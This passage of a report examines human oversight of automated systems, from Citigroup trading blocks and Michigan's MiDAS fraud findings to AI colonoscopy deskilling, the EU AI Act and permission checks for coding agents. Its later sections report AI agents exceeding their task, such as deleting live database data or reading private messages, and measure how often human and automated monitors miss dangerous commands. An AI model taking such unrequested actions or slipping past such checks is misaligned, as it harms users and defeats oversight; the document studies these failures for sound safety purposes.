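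The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. By then, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million. The usual monitors were on leave, and the team covering for them did not escalate the 284 alerts about unusually large orders.

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but they checked individual orders rather than the basket's total value. One blocked any order above $2 billion for a single stock. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, which was below that limit but far above the average of about $166,000 that the trader intended. A block on total value would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion, but the London desk had none.

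That limit was about 69 times the size of the intended trade, and the mistaken trade was 111 times the limit. When legitimate and mistaken orders differ so much in size, a hard block can stop the mistakes while rarely blocking legitimate orders. Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London 11 days after the error and reduced the limit for a single stock to $250 million. The hospital had no such gap, and its software could not always distinguish an urgent order for the two drugs from a careless one.

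Hard blocks in trading can cause losses by interrupting a task halfway. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a 2018 incident in which a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would offset each other. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order.

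Staff saw the rejected purchase first, split it in two and sent an order for 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. They noticed the rejected sale only afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and when it fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The limit had worked as designed on each order, but the software did not show staff that the two orders belonged together.

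### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The trader and the clinicians started the actions that software then checked. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software that could itself accuse people of fraud, find them guilty and begin collecting money from them. It was called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a contractor had recommended automation to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". By automating, the agency removed a human restraint that might have limited the damage when the rules were wrong.

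MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages employers reported. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits. The software would assign $400 of wages to every week, so the person would appear to have worked while claiming to be unemployed.

The software then sent the person a questionnaire. Under state law, fraud required intent, but if the person did not answer within 10 or 14 days, the software treated them as having deliberately misled the agency. It did the same if they gave "I needed the money" as the reason for their claim, even if they also denied giving false information on purpose. Some people never saw the questionnaire, because the agency kept using their old addresses after letters sent there had been returned.

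*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of the agency's own review of fraud findings that people had not appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

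News reports often give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public's *State review*, 2016). That review reversed 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017).

A person whose case was reversed may still have owed money. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most of the reversed cases in its final review involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud.

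The gap between 85% and 44% may reflect existing differences between the two groups of cases, rather than just the investigators' help. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to answer the questionnaire, and such findings may have been more common among the automated cases. The real proportions are unknown, but if these findings made up 73% of the automated cases and none of the investigated ones, and the reviewers reversed 44% of all other findings in both groups, that difference alone would explain the whole gap.

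It is unclear which cases were fully automated. The figures in the table imply that a computer program resolved 64% of the cases under review, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cites an agency estimate that about 14.8% of findings may have resulted from automatic decisions. The court also notes that human involvement varied from case to case.

An error rate of 44% after referral to an investigator is still very high. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the agency's review, gives some of the reasons. By then the agency had checked 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, it had averaged wages over a whole quarter.

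One faulty method accounted for almost 5,000 wrong findings in cases that staff had handled. Staff could decide fraud cases themselves, but they used the same rules as the software. Adding a person does little to correct a systematic error if that person has to apply the rule that caused it.

### Escape routes for urgent and reversible errors

The hospital patients needed a way past the block within hours, because a late antibiotic can't undo an infection that has already spread. A hospital could let clinicians declare an emergency, proceed at once and have a pharmacist review the order afterwards. This turns the hard stop into a soft one for emergencies, so clinicians could abuse it, but in the Pennsylvania trial they used the pneumonia exception after only seven of 194 alerts. More clinicians would probably be tempted to misuse a general box marked "urgent" than an exception for one named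 disease.

Whether such an exception is worthwhile depends on how often people need it and how much harm a delay does. If one in ten of the clinicians who would use it has a truly urgent case, the exception reduces total harm when delaying an urgent order is more than nine times as harmful as letting through an unnecessary one. The hospital can keep the hard stop if a pharmacist answers the phone within a minute, since the delay may do almost no harm, but it needs another way to approve urgent orders if nobody answers until the next morning. Companies also have to plan for times when the usual people are away, since Citigroup's monitoring desk had handed over its duties eight minutes before the mistaken order.

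A fraud accusation needs the opposite arrangement because the agency loses little by waiting a few weeks. It can delay the penalty until a person has checked the evidence and the claimant has had a real chance to reply. Michigan put the burden on claimants. They had 30 days to appeal, and the notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. If they missed the deadline and didn't pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Many learned of the accusation only after the deadline.

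Financial errors are easier to reverse than harm to health, but a long delay makes even them partly irreversible. In 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that a later settlement added $20 million, after the people affected had waited nearly nine years. Three of the five federal plaintiffs filed for bankruptcy in 2016 and listed the agency's claims among their debts, though other debts may have contributed to the bankruptcies.

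That lawsuit also offered little remedy. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of two agency supervisors, finding that the only four plaintiffs left had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

Citigroup's error cost less than it could have because the trading system divided the orders into small pieces and spread them over the day. When the trader cancelled the orders, the system had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. A company can build in a similar delay when an action is hard to reverse and waiting does little harm, but a hospital can't delay an urgent drug.

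None of these routes is enough to correct a systematic error if people can use them only one case at a time. In Michigan, a successful appeal cancelled one finding, but the rule that produced it kept producing others. Someone also needs the authority to suspend the rule for everyone, and a reason to look for faults before complaints accumulate.

Detecting a fault this large can take little work. If 85% of a system's findings are wrong and an agency thoroughly rechecks ten at random, there is about a one in 700 chance that fewer than five will turn out to be wrong. Reviewers must be free to question the rule and gather their own evidence, because staff who merely repeated MiDAS's calculation would have confirmed its answer every time.

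## How rare intervention affects the ability to intervene

In the benefits office example, staff corrected 60% of the software's wrong decisions every month, including the month with the fault. Staff who had hardly intervened for a year might do much worse, because they would be out of practice and know less about what the software had been doing. They might notice the fault late and then correct it badly. Restricting overrides could therefore lead to rarer but larger errors over months, even if nobody tries to get around the rule.

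### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic description of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate a process because they think its human operators are unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched the automation for a long time may perform like a beginner. When they take over after a fault, they may be unable to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Faults also tend to require unusual actions, which take more skill than normal operation.

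If sales forecasting works the same way, a planner who is out of practice will make more oversized overrides. In the earlier model of routine and event cases, a planner who adjusts only in event cases has a mean squared error of 32.5, compared with 100 for one who adjusts every forecast. Both figures assume that the planner's noise has a standard deviation of 10. If lack of practice raised it to 20, the first planner's error would rise to 62.5. The standard deviation would have to reach about 28 to cancel the benefit of fewer overrides, and by then the mean squared error in event cases would have risen from 100 to about 775.

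An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't have that time. People who no longer control a system lose track of its state and struggle to step in when it fails, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

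Trying to watch more carefully doesn't help operators much. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation can also hide a fault while it grows. Suppose a pipe in a heating system slowly clogs, and the controller compensates by opening a valve a little further each day. The temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open, then drops quickly. An operator opening the valve by hand would probably have noticed weeks earlier that they had to keep opening it further.

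### What 18 experiments found

Bainbridge's article is mostly an argument. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation in tasks such as air traffic control and process control. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did and by how well people performed, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means performance consistently improved with more automation, and −1 means it consistently got worse.

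| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved normal performance but made people worse at taking over after a breakdown. The method uses rankings, so it shows how consistent these effects were but not how large.

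The decline after failures is less certain than the improvement in normal conditions. Of the nine experiments that measured it, five found a decline, one found an improvement and three found almost no relationship. A test only for a decline gave a p-value of 0.03, but a test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.06.

The loss was steepest when the software went from analysing information to choosing an action. Onnasch and colleagues separately analysed six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this boundary, and found correlations of +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The boundary may well matter, but this is weak evidence for it. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

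Most participants were students, and the automation in these tests failed completely, so people had to do the task by hand. Failures are harder to notice when software keeps running but gives wrong answers. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the choice of the 18 experiments reasonable, but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think are fundamentally different from simple ones.

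### From more automation to fewer overrides

These experiments changed how much the software did, which is different from changing whether people may override it. Removing the override does increase automation, because software that acts unless a person vetoes the action is less automated than software that acts without allowing a veto. But the averages in the meta-analysis don't isolate the effect of removing it.

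Even before anyone restricts overrides, an automated decision system chooses the default, so it has also crossed the boundary where the loss seemed steepest. A planner who accepts 95% of the software's forecasts may be nearly as far out of the loop as one who has to accept them all.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), an experiment on pilots' tasks, offers a closer comparison. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot controlled the release of the weapon. In another, the computer did the whole task. People responded faster to a separate monitoring task in the first condition. This suggests that having something to do helps people stay alert, but a pilot who releases every weapon acts much more often than a planner who rarely uses a veto.

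The ability to intervene also depends on what people do with the time they save. Drivers who take up other tasks while using adaptive cruise control or highly automated driving are less aware of their surroundings than manual drivers, according to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research. Other tasks are more tempting in highly automated cars because cruise control still requires the driver to watch the road. The evidence on partial automation is less clear. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies found a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

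A company that bans overrides and then gives each planner three times as many products should therefore expect its planners to lose more awareness than if it had left their other work unchanged.

The form of the restriction probably matters too. A planner limited to 20 changes a month still has a reason to look through all 200 forecasts to find the 20 most worth changing. A planner who must explain each override has to examine the forecast before changing it. A planner who cannot override at all has little reason to look, so the out-of-the-loop problem is likely to be worst under a full ban. None of these studies tested this directly. A company could do so by randomly choosing which planners may override for a year, then giving both groups the same software failures to handle.

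### Doctors who became used to AI

The experiments in the meta-analysis also provide little evidence about skills that fade over months. The best-known recent evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma rose by 4 percentage points where the software was available and fell slightly elsewhere.

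Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happened when such software was switched off. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre once the software was in use. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

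Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways that the records don't show. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

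Detection with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without AI. If AI normally helps, this suggests something else had changed, such as the number of patients with adenomas. But a general loss of attention among the doctors could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, one of them at 39.7%. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months, with or without the introduction of AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this *regression to the mean* may explain some of the fall.

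Lack of practice is also an odd explanation for a decline in this study, because the doctors performed 648 examinations without AI in the later period, not many fewer than the 795 before. If the AI did affect them, it more likely changed their habits or attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without it.

The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths, per examination in both periods, so there was no sign that they missed more of them. But they found only about 90 in total, so the true detection rate could have risen or fallen by almost half. The study therefore supports a possible increase in missed adenomas but not a shift towards larger errors.

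### Newer studies of the same question

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for such a loss and found none.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

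| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, there was no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty still includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

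This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Polish one. The Norwegian researchers counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so they could not have detected a drop in how many smaller ones doctors found. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase. Because every doctor went through the phases in the same order, the comparison shares some weaknesses with the Polish one.

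*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. It compared 4,712 examinations with and without AI, matched on patient characteristics. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but points out that the study covered a single centre and no beginners, and that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

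A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern. It notes that doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 millimetres or larger, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths, so that they miss dangerous ones. If so, the software reduces small errors and increases large ones. But patients were not randomly assigned, and an invasive cancer is often hard to overlook, so the patients examined without AI may have had more cancers. The very low p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a difference between the two groups of patients.

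In all these studies, the doctor still made every decision, and nobody restricted overrides. The studies show that people may lose skill when they work with software, but that this is far from certain. They don't show how much skill a planner would lose by accepting forecasts for a year.

### Early warning from small overrides

The benefits office example can show how much losing the ability to intervene would matter. Suppose the office forbids overrides in normal months, when the software gets 2% of claims wrong, and allows them again once it notices the fault that raises the error rate to 30%.

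| Arrangement | Errors in a year |
|---|---|
| Overrides always allowed, fault lasts one month | 552 |
| Overrides only during the fault, staff correct 60% of wrong decisions | 361 |
| Overrides only during the fault, staff correct 30% | 451 |
| Overrides only during the fault, staff correct none | 541 |
| Staff correct 60%, but the fault runs unnoticed for an extra month | 641 |

Even if the staff lost all ability to correct errors, the office would make slightly fewer errors than if it always allowed overrides, because restricting overrides prevents so many unnecessary ones in normal months. A one-month delay in noticing the fault does more harm than losing that ability. In this example, the main value of small, frequent overrides is that a sudden increase warns the manager.

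Reviewing a random sample of claims could provide the same warning without letting staff change so many right decisions. Each month, the office could ask staff to decide 50 randomly chosen claims before seeing the software's answers. If staff judge these claims as they judge others, they will disagree with the software on about two claims in a normal month and ten in a month with the fault. If six disagreements trigger an investigation, the office will investigate needlessly in about one normal month in 60 and miss the fault about one time in 20. Staff would again have to gather their own evidence.

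### Keeping people in practice

Deciding cases before seeing the software's answer may also preserve skill. In *Borrowed or kept*, a 2026 writing experiment, the researchers told some participants to adopt an AI's output and required others to commit to their own position before consulting it. Twenty minutes later, everyone reasoned without AI. Those who had adopted the output did worse than people who had never used the AI, while those who had committed to a position first did not. Twenty minutes is too short to show a lasting loss of skill, but the result suggests that forming their own judgment first helps people even if they can see the software's answer afterwards.

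A planner could do the same by recording a forecast before seeing the default, which would still take effect. This would probably be better practice than making small overrides. A planner who adds 20 cases on a hunch learns little when sales miss the forecast by 50 for random reasons, and the graduate students in Lim and O'Connor's experiment kept making harmful adjustments despite constant feedback. The company could show planners how their forecasts compare with the software's over many months, especially for promotions, where their judgment matters most.

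Bainbridge suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The Polish centres unintentionally came close to testing the first idea, because their doctors worked without AI in almost half of the later examinations in the study. Their detection rate without AI still fell, so either regular practice was not enough to protect their skills or the fall had another cause. The Japanese doctors also had AI in only half of the rooms, and their performance did not decline.

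*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes *deskilling*, the loss of an ability, from *never-skilling*, in which people fail to develop it because AI does the work that would have taught them. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had learned to assess calls before they had a risk score. Their successors may catch fewer wrong scores, even if the software and the override rules stay the same. Bainbridge raised a similar concern in 1983, when many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. A company could have new planners make their own forecasts for several months before showing them the software's forecasts.

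Simulated faults can show whether people still notice errors. If the benefits office plants 20 wrong decisions among the claims and staff catch 12, their detection rate is probably between 36% and 81%. The office needs to remove the planted errors before they affect anyone. It also shouldn't plant too many, because Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often. Staff who expect planted errors may start to reject correct decisions, so the office should count these false alarms too.

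The evidence that such training works is limited. Onnasch and colleagues cite earlier research in which exposing people to failures during training affected how they used automation, but none of their 18 experiments included such exposure. Bainbridge writes that people need a realistic simulator to learn fast reactions, but that a simple one can teach them the basic behaviour of a process.

No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems with the information available, rather than a fixed response to each known fault. At the benefits office, staff who have practised only on mistyped incomes might miss a fault that makes the system misread dates. They would be better prepared if they had also practised checking a surprising decision against the original documents and looking for the same mistake in other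 claims.

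## What this means for human oversight of AI systems

A staff member who suspects that the benefits office's software has gone wrong could respond in three ways. She could correct an output, by changing the decision on one claim from "refuse" to "pay". She could refuse an action, by blocking a repayment demand to a claimant. Or she could stop the system, so that it decides no more claims until someone has checked it.

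People use the word "override" for stopping a system as well as for correcting its decisions, but this report has not used it to include stopping. Most of the evidence about planners, judges and loan officers concerns corrections. A limit that makes sense for corrections may be dangerous if it also applies to stopping the system.

### How sure a person needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that something is wrong, *B* the harm that intervening prevents if so, and *C* the harm that intervening does if nothing is wrong. Intervening reduces harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

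*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If wrongly paying a claim is as bad as wrongly refusing one, *B* equals *C* for a correction, so staff should change a decision only if they think it is more likely to be wrong than right.

Staff need much less certainty to stop the system. The office decides 1,000 claims a month, or about 50 each working day, and the faulty update made the software get 15 of those 50 wrong instead of one. Suppose staff can find and fix the fault by stopping the system for a day, and that one wrong decision is as bad as delaying ten claims by a day. Stopping the system delays 50 claims by a day, whether or not there is a fault. If there is one, stopping at the start of the month prevents 280 wrong decisions, which are as bad as delaying 2,800 claims by a day. Staff should therefore stop the system if they think the chance of a fault is more than about 1.8%.

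A slight suspicion can also be enough reason to refuse an action. If software asks a developer for permission to run a command, a needless refusal might waste two minutes, while a destructive command might set the developer back four hours. Refusing saves time on average if the risk of destruction is above about 0.8%.

If staff stopped the system whenever a fault was 5% likely, they would find no fault in 19 out of 20 stops, but every stop would still have been a good decision. A manager used to judging corrections would see a 95% failure rate and might introduce a quota or an approval rule. If the only person who can approve a stop is away for a week, the system will make about 75 wrong decisions in that time instead of five.

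A person can also stop a system without knowing the right answer. Planners do harm partly by replacing the software's number with a worse one, but someone who presses a stop button doesn't supply a number.

Stopping an automated system partway through a task can do damage. Citigroup lost $2.7 million in 2018 when only one of two matching orders went through, and software stopped halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. The more damage a stop would do, the surer people need to be that it's right, so designers should make it possible to stop a system safely before they decide who may stop it.

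Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after a security incident involving its AI agents. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would also pause other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. These interventions were rare and large, but there is no evidence that a lack of small ones made them necessary.

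### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text published by the European Commission, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to reject an output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

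An override quota that left a loan officer unable to reject an output until next month would be hard to reconcile with the words "in any particular situation". A rule that requires a reason for each override fits better, because the officer can always give one. The article requires these abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", which may leave some room for limits. It doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch.

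These duties don't apply yet, because an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. For stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports that the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, AI in regulated products such as medical devices got a 12-month delay, which moves its date to August 2028. Software that forecasts ketchup sales probably doesn't count as high-risk, but software that assesses loan applicants does.

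### Whether people can do what the rules assume

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Ben Green argued that rules like this wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Many of them allow a government to use a controversial algorithm on condition that a person reviews its decisions. That condition protects the public only if the person can recognise and correct the algorithm's errors, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't do so reliably.

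If he is right, the condition permits the use of faulty algorithms without protecting people from their errors. It makes these algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and software vendors blame errors on the low-level employees who approved them.

Green doesn't want governments to drop human oversight and rely on algorithms alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that any planned human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

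Much of the other evidence supports him. For example, most bail judges made poor overrides, and Michigan's staff made wrong fraud findings by following the software's rules.

People's ability to oversee a system depends on conditions that an organisation can often control. The documents Green studied include policies for the risk tool in Allegheny County, where hotline staff later turned out to have caught many wrong scores because they had heard the calls themselves. Overseers can also be useful even if they aren't good at corrections. A sudden rise in overrides can warn of a fault, and staff who can't tell which claims are wrong may still notice that the system needs to be stopped.

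This reply weakens Green's claim about ability but does little to answer his claim about false reassurance. A law that only requires a person to be present treats the Allegheny hotline and the Michigan investigators alike. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one specialist complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" that frees them from worrying about the AI. It is hard to measure how often agencies adopt worse algorithms for this reason, since nobody knows what they would otherwise have chosen. But Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an agency can test its own staff on its own software.

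### Asking permission for single actions

An *AI agent* is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands or changing files. Many agents that developers use to write code ask for permission before certain actions. The action waits until the developer answers, as a blocked drug order waits for a pharmacist. If the developer turns on automatic approval, the agent proceeds unless somebody interrupts it.

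Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced ones in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops, usually about 45 seconds.)

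Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It also notes other possible explanations, including that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users have to approve actions by default. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

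In August 2026 the company went further and began to replace most permission requests with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check. Edits within the project and actions that only read information skip it. A separate AI model examines everything else and blocks what looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it must ask the user how to proceed.

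The main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). During a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

| Who caught the dangerous command | Testers |
|---|---|
| Both the person and the automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
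| Only the person | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check caught 89%. People caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed, so asking them as well would have added little. People caught about 17% of commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing, but weaker evidence about how often they do so at work, because the testers weren't using their own files and had nothing to lose. The fall during a session may partly reflect differences between people, if those who click quickly also reach 50 requests sooner. The company was also evaluating its own product.

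The automated check did less well in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes changes.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Such unrequested harm was less common with the automated check at every level of severity. If removing small interventions made the remaining harm larger, one would expect serious harm to be more common with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

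### When small requests lead to broad permissions

Frequent permission requests can backfire, much like the size floor in Sydney. A developer tired of approving commands one at a time may approve them all in advance.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed its coding agent, Codex, to run any command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, this permission covers far more than the few commands they had been annoyed at having to approve. At Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

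Accident reports suggest that how people review agents' actions matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Human review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request didn't show what the command would do, with some reports involving both. These numbers don't measure the risk of automatic approval, because nobody counted the sessions in which it caused no harm.

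OpenAI also uses a second AI agent as a reviewer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits the damage the agent can do. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The main agent found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions, so it asked the user about three, compared with 720 under manual approval.

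### Better judgment or less attention

The number of interventions can't show whether people are supervising an agent well. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful.

| Developer | Interventions | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Watches closely and interrupts | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Has largely stopped watching | 8 | 1 | 7 |

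The last two developers intervene equally often, but one catches six times as many harmful actions.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are inattentive. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. But if 3% of requests deserved refusal, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but the higher rejection rate for plans than for single commands doesn't prove that they pay more attention to larger decisions, because each plan covers many commands. If a plan covered 16 commands and users independently refused 3% of commands, they would refuse at least one command in about 39% of plans.

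An independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), tested whether fewer, better-chosen requests help. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and payments. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

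| Who decided | Requests shown | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI model allowed eight actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 54% |
| Rules the participant had set, such as "never" or "ask" | 10.9 on average | 40% |

The AI model passed on all seven excessive actions, which made up 70% of its requests, compared with 39% when participants saw everything. Participants still didn't block more of them. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from filtering over a long working day. But it doesn't support the idea that people automatically become more careful when they get fewer requests.

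The rules didn't help because participants chose "ask" for 81% of them and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Yan can't say why they approved more than the other groups, but they felt just as much in control. Some approvals were probably sensible, because phoning the airport counted as going beyond the task and almost everyone was happy for the assistant to do it.

Developers surveyed about their use of AI agents show signs of both fatigue and good judgment. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. But 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69% interrupted or redirected agents. Developers may well read fewer requests but still notice the important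 ones.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) studied 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their AI agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. That could be harmless for an action such as reading a public web page. But developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without a close look more often than others did.

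A company could test whether experienced users supervise better by planting simulated dangerous actions in the sessions of new and experienced users and counting how many each group stopped in time. Anthropic's testers answered permission requests, so their results don't show how well someone who watches and interrupts would do. That person has to act in time, and an agent can delete a folder before anyone reaches the stop key. The company should also follow the same users as they gain experience, because a difference between new and experienced users could come from learning or from differences between the people in each group.

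### What to restrict and what to leave free

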